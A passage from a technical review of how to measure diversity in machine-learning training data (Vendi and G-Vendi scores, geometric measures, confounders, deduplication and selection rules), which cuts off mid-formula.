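The calculation is feasible for large datasets. A similarity matrix for a million documents has a trillion entries, but if similarity is the dot product of two documents' embeddings, a much smaller matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. This matrix has one row and one column for each embedding dimension, so 1,024-dimensional embeddings give about a million entries.

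The Vendi score can still fall when items move apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three arrows at angles of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians and use cosine similarity. Turning the last arrow to 2.1 radians moves it further from both others but lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because reversing an arrow leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so arrows that point in opposite directions count as alike. The last arrow is already more than a right angle from the first, and turning it further brings it closer to the direction opposite the first.

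The Vendi score also comes in different orders, which weigh rare kinds differently. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) derived them from a family of measures in ecology called Hill numbers, and *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) gives the general formula for order α:

Vendi_α(S) = exp((1 / (1 − α)) log Σ λᵢ^α).

The ordinary score is the limit as α approaches 1. The score at order 0 is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and at order 2 it is 1 / Σ λᵢ². Changing the order can change which of two datasets scores higher. This happens with two sets of 100 documents, where the similarity is again 1 between documents on the same topic and 0 between documents on different topics.

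| Set | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on A, 5 on B, 5 on C | 3 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| 50 on A, 50 on B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Order 0 ranks the uneven set higher because it has more topics. The other two orders rank the even set higher because a single topic makes up nine-tenths of the uneven one.

### The Vendi score on gradients

An embedding represents what an item is about. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead represents an item by the change that training on it would cause in a model. The paper calls the resulting measure the G-Vendi score and computes it as follows.

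1. Gradient. Run a small proxy model on the item and compute the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one number per weight, each giving how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. For a problem x with solution y, the loss is −log P(y | x), so it is high when the model finds the solution unlikely. The proxy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, which Jung and colleagues used without further training.
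2. Normalisation. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Projection. Multiply the result by a random matrix of +1s and −1s to shrink it from half a billion numbers to 1,024. This approximately preserves the angles between gradients.
4. Vendi formula. Use the products of the shortened gradients as the similarities, and compute the Vendi score.

The motivation comes from a standard approximation. Suppose one training step on item z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient and η is a small step size. The loss on another item z′ then falls by about

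η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

Two items with gradients in the same direction therefore have much the same effect on the rest of the model's performance. Jung and colleagues reasoned that a set whose gradients point in many directions would help with more kinds of test question. The next section discusses this hypothesis.

Gradients might reflect differences in solution method, while embeddings reflect differences in wording. Two problems about trading cards get similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if they need different arithmetic. The loss in G-Vendi covers only the solution, given the problem. Its gradient depends on how the proxy model would have to change to produce the solution's steps, and replacing the cards with lemons changes few of those steps.

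Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which Jenny has six Pokémon cards, Orlando has two more than Jenny, Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the question is how many they have altogether. The nearest problem by embedding was also about Pokémon cards, but the question was how many were left after one child shared his with his siblings. The nearest by gradient was about four people with lemons, but each person's number again depended on another's, and the question was again the total. The solutions to the lemon problem and the original also open with almost the same stock sentence, so the gradient may reflect the wording of the answer as well as the method.

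In a larger comparison, Jung and colleagues deliberately separated method from topic by using a language model to write two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. For DiverseReason, they gave the model 10,000 example problems but only 100 personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people that steer the subject and phrasing. For DiversePersona, they gave it 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. In samples of 10,000 problems, DiverseReason had the higher G-Vendi score (63 against 52), while DiversePersona had the higher Vendi score on embeddings (24.5 against 22.0). The two scores use the same formula and differ only in how they represent the problems.

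The representation and the formula can be chosen separately. For example, *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) applies the mean-distance formula above to projected gradients, measuring diversity as 1 minus the mean cosine similarity between them.

Computing gradients takes more compute than computing embeddings because it requires a backward pass through the model. *Spokes* reduces the compute by using only the last few layers. On a sample of 100 documents, gradients from the last two layers of Qwen3-0.6B-Base ranked pairs by similarity much as the full gradients did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For the proxy model in *Prismatic Synthesis*, two layers gave a correlation of only 0.26, and three gave 0.92. Curators who use this shortcut should therefore check it on each new proxy model.

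### Volume and other geometric measures

Geometric measures treat embeddings as points in space and measure the volume they take up or the shape they form. One of the older ones is the log-determinant,

L = log det(K + εI),

where K is the similarity matrix, I is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and ε is a tiny constant. The determinant of K is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the embeddings. Similar items make the box thin, and one pair of exact copies flattens it completely. So does having more items than there are numbers in each embedding, which is why users add ε. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a case with three items in which raising the similarity of one pair from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312, although the items have become more alike.

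Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, propose a measure called PLDiv, based on topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect. Picture a ball growing around every point. Each point starts as its own cluster, and two clusters merge when their balls meet. If ℓᵢ is the scale at which a cluster disappears by merging into another, then

PLDiv = (1/4) Σ ℓᵢ².

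An exact copy of a point merges immediately and adds nothing to PLDiv. The formula squares the scale at which each point merges, which makes the measure sensitive to outliers. A single point that merges at a scale of 10 adds as much as 100 points that merge at a scale of 1. Ba and colleagues drew eight pairs of point clouds, with one cloud in each pair designed to be more diverse. PLDiv ranked all eight pairs as intended, while the Vendi score ranked seven. This is modest evidence, because the designers of PLDiv also decided which clouds counted as more diverse.

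Geometric Kernel Diversity is closer to coverage. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, place a hill of volume 1 over every item and measure the volume of all the hills together, counting any overlap once:

GKD = ∫ φ(distance from z to the nearest item) dz.

Here z runs over every location in the space and φ gives the height of a hill at a given distance from its centre. Unlike C(S), the formula needs no pool, because it covers the space itself. For two items at distance r, and the hill shape that Ban and colleagues recommend, it reduces to

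GKD = 1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²),

where σ sets the width of the hills. Two copies score 1 and two very distant items score nearly 2. The weak point is σ. If the items are 10 units apart, the score is 1.98 with σ = 1 but 1.45 with σ = 10.

### Properties a measure should have

So many failures led Mironov and Prokhorenkova to ask what any good measure must do. For sets of a fixed size, they propose three requirements:

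- Monotonicity. If some pairs of items move apart and none move closer, diversity must rise.
- Uniqueness. Replacing an item that has no copy in the set with a copy of another item must lower diversity.
- Continuity. A tiny change in the distances must not make the score jump.

They checked 14 existing measures and found that none met all three requirements. Mean distance fails uniqueness, as the piles at the corners of the square show. The Vendi score fails both monotonicity and uniqueness. They then constructed two measures that meet all three requirements, but proved that both are NP-hard to compute, so they are impractical for large sets.

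Ban and colleagues proved that GKD meets all three requirements for points in Euclidean space. In many dimensions, they estimate it by random sampling, which takes time proportional to the number of items. The estimate varies slightly between runs, so the proof covers only the exact value.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova also proved that if a measure satisfies uniqueness and continuity, its score for a set of fixed size does not depend on which items are duplicated. Ninety-eight copies of one page plus two other pages must get the same score as those three pages copied about 33 times each. A curator who wants a measure to penalise this imbalance therefore has to give up one of the two requirements. The Vendi score does penalise it, which is one reason to keep using it despite its failures.

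Su and colleagues tested diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They changed variety, balance and disparity one at a time, first with artificial points and then with sentences from Wikipedia, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Six measures did well on every component with the artificial points, but none did so on the real sentences. For mean distance, the rank correlation with the correct order, averaged over the components, was about half as high on real text as on artificial points.

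The best overall was graph entropy. It divides each item's distances to all others by their total, so that they act as shares, and adds up the entropies:

G = −Σᵢ Σⱼ f_ij log f_ij, where f_ij = d_ij / Σₖ d_ik.

On real text, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. These results are for single sentences, so they may not hold for whole documents. About 18% of the sentences were also not really about their assigned topic.

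### What the user has to choose

Every measure in this section requires the curator to decide which axis of diversity matters, such as topic, style or reasoning step, and to find a representation that captures it. When Su and colleagues replaced their embedding model with one built to capture writing style, the measures no longer tracked topic. Results can also differ between embedding models meant for the same axis. Mean distance, for example, was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third.

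Representations can also pick up unintended features. In *Spokes*, documents chosen for a high Vendi score on embeddings averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample. Embedding models average over the words of a text, which may make short documents look more distinctive than long ones.

The similarity function often has a setting of its own. DCScore, another measure in the survey by Su and colleagues, estimates how easily a classifier could tell each item from the rest:

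DCScore = Σᵢ exp(K_ii/τ) / Σₖ exp(K_ik/τ).

The setting τ controls how much a small difference counts. A set with one document from each topic in the six-document pool scores 1.73 with τ = 1 and 3.00 with τ = 0.1.

Sample size also affects these scores. Graph entropy is a sum over items, so it grows with the set even if the mix stays the same. The Vendi score tends to rise too, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found with image collections. It cannot exceed the number of items or, if similarity is a dot product of embeddings, the number of dimensions in an embedding. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) relies on a dimension limit of 1,024 to compare image sets of different sizes, but notes that this reduces the bias without removing it. The same limit applies to G-Vendi with 1,024-dimensional gradients, although Jung and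 colleagues describe the score as unbounded.

Their own figures show that comparing G-Vendi scores across sample sizes can be misleading. DiverseReason scored higher than DiversePersona in samples of 10,000 and again in samples of 50,000. But DiversePersona's score at 50,000, about 88, was well above DiverseReason's score of 63 at 10,000.

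## Do diversity scores predict how well a trained model generalises?

Curators compute diversity scores because they expect more diverse training sets to produce models that perform better on new kinds of data. Researchers test this by training many models on sets with different scores and checking whether performance rises with the score. But more diverse sets usually differ in other ways too, and any of these differences could explain a better model.

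### Claims of diversity

Many dataset creators never measure diversity. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators had presented as diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. One that did was an image collection whose creators argued that earlier collections leaned towards America and Europe, which hurt classifiers on images from elsewhere. They employed photographers in 63 countries, so a reader can check the collection's geographic variety by counting countries. Other claims of diversity are harder to check. Of the 21 datasets that researchers had collected by sampling the real world, 13 lacked details of when and where the data was collected or who collected it.

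Zhao and colleagues also found that curators tend to confuse scale with diversity. Adding data can't reduce the number of kinds in a set, but it can make their balance worse, for example when most of the new pages cover a topic that was already common.

### Validity and reliability

In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) argue that NLP researchers should judge their measures the way social scientists judge measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as self-esteem. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture, and it is reliable if repeated measurements agree. The number of tokens in a dataset would be a perfectly reliable measure of topic diversity, since every count gives the same answer, but it would have no validity.

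Researchers can check the validity of a diversity measure in several ways. They can ask whether it covers the whole concept, which a measure of dialect diversity fails to do if it recognises only a few major dialects. They can compare it with other measures of the same axis of diversity. They can also test whether it separates datasets that are known to differ, as Su and colleagues do with a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences.

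Su and colleagues point out that a correlation between a score and a model's performance does not show that the score measures diversity, because the score may also pick up something else that helps the model. Conversely, a valid measure of topic diversity may not predict performance on a test where topic makes no difference. Even when a score both measures diversity and predicts performance, the cause remains somewhat uncertain. None of the 21 measures in that benchmark responded strongly to variety, balance or disparity alone, so a curator can't tell from a good correlation which of them to increase.

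### What else changes along with diversity

A confounder is something that varies with diversity and also affects the model, so it can create a false effect or hide a real one. Five confounders matter most here.

| Confounder | How it can mislead | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger sets tend to have higher scores and also train better models | Use the same number of items and training steps in every set |
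| Quality | A broad set may draw on better or worse sources than a narrow one | Take all items from one source or generator, or match the sets on average quality |
| Item length | Longer items give the model more to learn from and can change the diversity score | Choose items within a narrow range of lengths |
| Difficulty | A set that reaches into rare kinds of problem may contain harder ones | Match the share of items that a reference model can solve |
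| Closeness to the benchmark | A broad set may contain more items like the test questions | Test on several benchmarks from other sources, and match the sets on their similarity to each |

Two sets with equal numbers of documents may contain very different numbers of tokens because their documents differ in length. A researcher can equalise both counts only by matching document lengths as well.

Response length can be a strong predictor of how well a fine-tuned model performs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, built sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 instructions. To even out quality, they replaced the original responses with new ones written by a single large model. Of the measures they tried, average response length correlated most strongly with the fine-tuned model's score (0.73), followed by the entropy of the tokens in the responses (0.58). When they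 repeated one experiment using only responses of about 500 tokens, models still did better as the responses covered a wider range of tokens, so length does not explain that trend.

Using one generator makes quality roughly equal, but matching groups of items by their measured value is stricter. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* defines an item's value as the change in a model's loss on a small reference set when the item is added to the training data. The researchers formed groups with nearly the same average item value, drawing some from a single topic cluster and others from as many as 20. The values of the groups as a whole varied much more than their item averages. In one fine-tuning test with groups of 128 items, models averaged 35.2% accuracy on a set of benchmarks when the researchers chose groups by their value as a whole, compared with 34.2% when they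 chose at random and 33.5% when they chose by average item value.

The mixture of items therefore matters even when the items are equally good individually, though this does not mean that more diverse mixtures were better. In the paper's analysis, diverse gradients are a reason to distrust item scores, because updates that pull the weights in different directions partly cancel out. Gradient diversity predicted the size of the gap between a group's value and the average for its items, with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63, but the group's value could be above or below that average.

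A diversity score can correlate with accuracy because the more diverse training sets are also closer to the benchmark. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between diversity and accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, across seven synthetic training sets. The sets differed in how many of the examples used to generate them came from GSM8K's own training data. The paper attributes the gain in accuracy to diversity because the set generated entirely from GSM8K examples produced a better model than the original GSM8K training data did. This suggests that closeness to the benchmark is not the whole explanation, but the share of GSM8K examples changed along with diversity, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

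### Three hundred training sets from one pool

Jung and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. To test their G-Vendi score, they varied the diversity of the data while trying to keep its size and quality fixed. They studied mathematics problems and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The experiment had four stages.

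1. Generate a pool. For each task, they showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, five random examples from existing datasets and asked for a new one. The mathematics examples came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They repeated this until they had 1.5 million items per task.
2. Draw subsets. They drew 300 in total, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 items for mathematics and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference.
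3. Train. They fine-tuned a small model on each subset, using Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics and DeBERTa-v3-large for inference.
4. Test. They measured each model on seven benchmarks per task that they considered out-of-distribution, and compared the results with the subset's diversity scores.

Random draws from one pool all have much the same diversity, so in the second stage the team deliberately built subsets that differed more. To raise diversity, they clustered the pool and took similar numbers of items from each cluster. To lower it, they started with a few random items and kept adding others that closely resembled those already chosen. They also mixed subsets of different kinds. They clustered and matched items using both gradients and embeddings, so that the subsets would vary in diversity on either kind of score.

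They also adjusted the test results for difficulty. If a_b is a model's accuracy on benchmark b, and r_b is the accuracy of the same base model trained on the full pool, then

performance = (1/7) Σ a_b / r_b, summed over the seven benchmarks.

Suppose the reference model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and another model scores 81% and 16%. The ratios of the second model's scores to the reference model's are 0.9 and 0.8, so the four-point drop on the hard benchmark counts for more than the nine-point drop on the easy one.

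The next table gives the rank correlation between each measure and performance. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the training sets in the same order as the models' results do, and 0 means no relation. Skill-set entropy uses a language model to label the skills each problem requires, then takes the entropy over the labels.

| Measure | Mathematics, unseen benchmarks | Inference, unseen benchmarks | Mathematics, in-distribution tests |
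|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Skill-set entropy | 0.812 | not applicable | 0.695 |
| Vendi on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | −0.341 |

G-Vendi came first in every column, although its proxy model was one-fourteenth the size of the embedding model. It led by a wide margin in mathematics and a narrower one in inference, where the ordinary Vendi score also did well.

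On the unseen benchmarks, models trained on a diverse set of 10,000 mathematics problems also often beat models trained on a less diverse set of 100,000 from the same pool. The less diverse sets may have included some that the team had deliberately narrowed, so this doesn't show that 10,000 diverse problems beat 100,000 random ones. Size mattered more on the in-distribution tests, which used held-out questions from GSM8K and MATH. Very low diversity still hurt performance on these tests, but at 100,000 problems, raising the G-Vendi score above about 40 did not necessarily improve it further.

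The researchers checked whether the result depended on their choice of models. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the proxy, the correlation on sets of 10,000 was 0.909, compared with 0.898 for the original proxy. The correlation fell to 0.772 with a version of the original proxy that had not been tuned to follow instructions. They also trained three models on five of the subsets, and the more diverse sets gave better results each time.

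### Reasoning patterns and personas

The scores may disagree because of how the two sets of mathematics problems described earlier were made. DiverseReason came from many example problems and few personas, while DiversePersona came from few example problems and many personas.

| Training set | Performance, 10,000 problems | Performance, 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 54.8 | 63.5 |
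| DiversePersona | 38.2 | 42.1 |

G-Vendi ranked DiverseReason and DiversePersona in the right order, but the Vendi score on embeddings did not. At 50,000 problems, however, the embedding scores were nearly tied, at 30.8 for DiverseReason and 31.2 for DiversePersona, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

Jung and colleagues conclude that variety in a problem's subject and phrasing does little for mathematical reasoning. But their experiment has only one set of each type, and the number of example problems differed by a factor of 100. DiversePersona might also have performed worse because its 100 examples covered a narrow range of difficulty. The variety that embeddings detect may still be useful for a chatbot that has to talk to many kinds of people.

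### Generating data where the pool is thin

If diverse gradients help, a developer could create data to produce them. Jung and colleagues do this with Prismatic Synthesis, which starts from an existing dataset and repeats three steps.

1. Cluster the current items by their gradients. The number of clusters is 1% of the number of items.
2. Show a language model a few items from the pool and ask it to write new ones.
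3. Compute the gradients of the new items, and keep only those that fall in the smaller half of the clusters.

Each round adds data to the sparse parts of the pool, and the next round's examples come from the enlarged pool. For mathematics, the team began with 94,000 problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the new ones, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved each three times. The team kept a problem only if at least two of its solutions agreed on the answer, and removed anything that matched or paraphrased a benchmark question. This left one million problems.

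A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these problems averaged 75.3% across seven difficult benchmarks and ranked first among all the models compared on four of them. A rival model of the same size, trained on solutions from a generator about 20 times larger, averaged 72.8% and scored lower on six of the seven. The same method produced 515,000 inference examples, and a model trained on them averaged 74.3% on unseen benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for one trained on a mixture of 943,000 examples from existing datasets.

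These comparisons show that the method makes good training data, but the datasets differ in their starting problems, generators and filters as well as their diversity. In a cleaner test, performance levelled off at between 50,000 and 100,000 problems for both ordinary and persona-based generation. However, the researchers tested these alternatives only up to 100,000 problems, so they could not compare their own million-problem set with one of the same size made without the clustering step.

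### How far the G-Vendi result reaches

The 300 training runs are strong evidence that G-Vendi can rank training sets from the same pool by how well the resulting models generalise. Because the researchers varied diversity themselves, the runs are better evidence than a survey of existing datasets. But the correlation is partly due to the wide range of scores they tested. A curator choosing between a random set and a slightly more varied one works within a much narrower range, where the score may predict generalisation less well.

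The experiment also does not show whether a curator should give up quality for diversity, or how much. All the items for a task came from one generator with one set of instructions, so no subset gained diversity by accepting worse items, as the one-per-topic selection from the six-document pool does. Jung and colleagues accept this limit, stating that the correlation appears only when quality is carefully controlled and that G-Vendi should not be the sole basis for comparing datasets from different sources.

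Items from the same pool may not have been equally useful. Average perplexity is a mean of item scores and ignores how items differ from one another, yet it correlated with performance at −0.631 in mathematics, and the correlation was positive in inference. So either the subsets differed in some property of the individual items as well as in diversity, or the diverse subsets happened to contain more predictable mathematics. Difficulty could be one such property. The experiment fixed the number of items but not their difficulty or length, and sampling evenly across clusters could bring in more of the rare, harder problems that resemble the college-level benchmarks.

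The seven mathematics benchmarks also differed in how far they were from the training data. One of them, GSM-IC, consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, and some of the examples that the generator imitated came from GSM8K.

The evidence that G-Vendi is best also comes from the researchers who proposed it. A similar concern applies to a study of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow requests. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples using a range of selection methods and tested 11 existing diversity measures on them. They found that each measure gives higher scores to sets chosen by its own criterion. After studying the measures' errors, they designed a new measure, NovelSum, to correct them. When they tested it on the same 53 sets, it had the highest correlation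 with performance, about 0.97. NovelSum also did well with a second language model, but a measure designed to correct errors on particular datasets has an advantage on those datasets.

G-Vendi has less of this problem, because its formula came from a theory of how training works. Still, the team clustered gradients to make some of the 300 subsets more or less diverse, which favours a score computed on gradients. They also clustered embeddings for this purpose, which should have helped the embedding measures equally.

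Other work already optimises for the score, including *Spokes*, which applies it to pretraining data. But a score that predicts performance across ready-made sets may stop doing so once a program searches for sets that maximise it. Nguyen and Ploeger warn against blindly optimising a diversity measure because the search can overlook other things that matter, such as whether the text is relevant.

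### Digits and chest X-rays

Results look very different when researchers have less control over the data. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested diversity measures on two image collections, training a standard image classifier from scratch on each candidate set.

The first collection was MorphoMNIST, which contains handwritten digits that software can make thinner, thicker, broken or swollen. The team built nine training sets, five with one style of digit and four that combined plain digits with one altered style. The task was too easy to show much, as all nine models had an AUC between 0.989 and 0.994 out of a maximum of 1. Two measures computed on short text descriptions of the images correlated moderately with these results, at 0.52 and 0.58. But the combined sets had 120,000 images and the others 60,000. The measure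 of word overlap gave one value to every small set and another to every large one, so its correlation could reflect size instead of diversity.

The second collection, PadChest, has chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, taken with two makes of scanner. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The researchers compared the full training set with four subsets, one for each sex and one for each scanner. The table lists them in order of AUC. The Vendi score here uses image features from a pretrained network. The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares the features of a training set with those of a reference set, and a lower value means a closer match.

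| Training set | Images | Cases of pneumothorax | Vendi score | FID | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| All patients | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Vendi score barely predicted AUC. Their rank correlation is 0.1 on these figures, and the score ranked the Philips set first although that set produced the second-worst model. The other image and metadata measures that needed no reference set did little better, with correlations of 0.4 or less. FID's correlation is 0.7, but Sourget and colleagues note that it requires the test set as its reference. It therefore measures closeness to the benchmark, one of the confounders listed above.

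The highest correlation, 0.8, was for a measure of how much the radiologists' reports differed in meaning. The five sets had the same score on this measure to two decimal places, so their ranking depended on tiny differences. With only five sets, a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

One set was twice the size of the others, and the number of pneumothorax cases ranged from 36 to 306, which would make prediction harder for any measure. Ranking the sets by number of cases gives a correlation of 0.5 with AUC, better than any of the image measures that worked without a reference set. The study doesn't contradict the G-Vendi result, because it didn't test that score or hold size and class balance fixed. It does show how little can be learned from a diversity score about datasets as a hospital would find them.

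A radiology resident interviewed for the study named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. Yet adding a second scanner to the training data seemed to teach the model a shortcut. The two scanners supplied about the same number of images, but 270 of the 306 pneumothorax cases came from the Philips machine, so a model could associate the look of Imaging Dynamics images with health. The test set had three pneumothorax cases from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. A model trained on both scanners gave all three an unusually low probability of disease, while a model trained only on Philips images classified them better. Three images are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the imbalance in cases makes a shortcut plausible.

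## How can one selection rule weigh quality against diversity?

No subset in the G-Vendi experiment had to include worse items, but a curator working from a web crawl usually has to give up some quality for variety. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding how much, and most are based on the assumption that each additional similar item is less useful.

### Diminishing returns

A mixed set can beat the best-scored one if each further item on a topic teaches the model less than the one before. Suppose that n items on a topic are worth the topic's quality times √n. A curator has 100 places to fill from topic A, with quality 5, and topic B, with quality 3. The first item on A is worth 5 points, but the second adds only 2.1, which is less than the 3 points that the first item on B would add. The value of x items from A and 100 − x from B is

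V(x) = 5√x + 3√(100 − x).

The value is highest when one more item on either topic would add the same amount. This happens when the numbers of items are in the ratio 5² to 3², or about 74 to 26.

| Items from A | Items from B | Value if B has quality 3 | Value if B has quality −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 74 | 26 | 58.3 | 37.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 56.6 | 28.3 |

The last column shows the totals if items from topic B do harm, as garbled or false text might. Each item from B then lowers the total, so the curator should take all 100 items from A. Mixing therefore makes sense only if the weaker items are ordinary rather than harmful.

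The best split also depends on how fast returns diminish. If n items are worth quality times n^p, the best ratio of A to B is (5/3)^(1/(1 − p)), which gives the 74 to 26 split when p = 0.5 but 99 to 1 when p = 0.9. The square root is only an illustration, and a curator seldom knows the true curve for any topic. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) found that pretraining sets with higher average quality scores did not steadily give better benchmark results. This is some evidence of diminishing returns to quality, but a poor quality score would produce the same pattern.

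### Rare cases

Another argument for breadth is that individually rare cases can be common when taken together. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species in many settings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

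Feldman assumes that a model may fail on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If one of these makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its single example corrects the model's answers on about 1/n of future cases. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the example brings almost no benefit. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind it is, so it has to fit both kinds to gain from the useful ones.

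Feldman estimates the size of the effect using 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

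The theorem is about learning algorithms, but a curator who deletes those single examples causes the same loss, since a model can't learn from an example it never receives. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support the theory, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

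The same argument creates a problem for any rule that favours unusual items. *SoK* (2023) points out that mislabelled or low-quality examples in long-tailed data are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

### Filtering followed by deduplication

The simplest rule is to remove every item below a quality threshold and remove copies in a separate step, which can come before or after. This rule needs no weight to balance quality against diversity, because it promotes diversity only by removing copies.

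Comparing every pair of documents in a web crawl would take too long, so curators often use MinHash, which finds near-copies by comparing short summaries of the documents. Penedo and colleagues ran it on FineWeb in four steps.

1. Split each document into all its runs of five words.
2. Apply 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and record the lowest number from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents record the same number equals the share of their combined runs that appear in both.
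3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if they agree on all 8 numbers in any bucket.
4. Link duplicates into clusters, so that two documents that both match a third end up together, and keep one random document from each cluster.

Two documents that share a fraction s of their runs match with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and over 99.9% when s is 0.9.

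The compute MinHash needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so it can handle whole crawls. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues applied it to 12.7 billion documents and removed 24% of them. They had to split the corpus into 32 parts and process each separately, so they missed near-copies that fell in different parts. Semantic deduplication takes more compute because it compares embeddings pair by pair within clusters.

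Removing copies can also lower quality. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated 96 crawl snapshots against one another, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on the text that survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, which they had first deduplicated on its own. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, perhaps because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls. They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, deduplicates first and later repeats some documents according to how many duplicates they had.

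The rule also does little for breadth. With three places to fill from the six-document pool, it still takes all of topic A.

### Quotas for each topic

With a quota, the curator divides a fixed budget among topics according to a domain mixture, then fills each topic's share with its best-scoring items. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but under the square-root model above, each topic's share would be proportional to the square of its quality.

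Dividing the pool into topics takes one pass of a classifier or one round of clustering, and ranking the items within each topic takes little compute. But a quota guarantees places to every group, even one with no good items. If the only document on topic C were spam, an equal quota would still select it. Groups can also be too broad. *Spokes* argues that clusters describe a corpus only coarsely, so the selection may miss rare kinds of text within a cluster.

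Some methods adjust the shares during selection. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Harnessing Diversity for Important Data Selection in Pretraining Large Language Models*, divide the pool into clusters and estimate how much training on each would improve the model by testing a few of its items, which avoids scoring every document this way. Their method then favours clusters with high estimates and clusters it has seldom chosen. *Learning from the Best, Differently* applies quotas to kinds of quality instead of topics. Scores for language, knowledge and difficulty tend to rise together, so the method converts them into uncorrelated scores and takes the best documents on each. QuaDMix, a related rule, balances several quality scores across domains.

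Density sampling avoids groups altogether. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, estimate how crowded the embedding space is around an item y by adding up its similarities to everything in the pool,

density(y) = Σ k(x, y), for every item x in the pool,

where k is a similarity that fades with distance. The method then samples items with a probability that falls as density rises. An exact calculation would need every pair of items, but an approximation reduces the number of operations from the order of N² to N log N for a pool of N items. The method must sample at random, since simply taking the items with the lowest density, or the highest, performed poorly. Density measures coverage only, so a curator who also cares about quality has to bring it in separately.

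### Greedy selection with a coverage function

Quotas need someone to decide what counts as a group. Greedy selection instead uses a score that can be calculated for any candidate set. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that would raise the score most, until the budget is full.

A common choice for the number is the facility-location function, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as

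F(S) = Σ max s_ij, summed over every i in the pool, with the maximum over every j in S,

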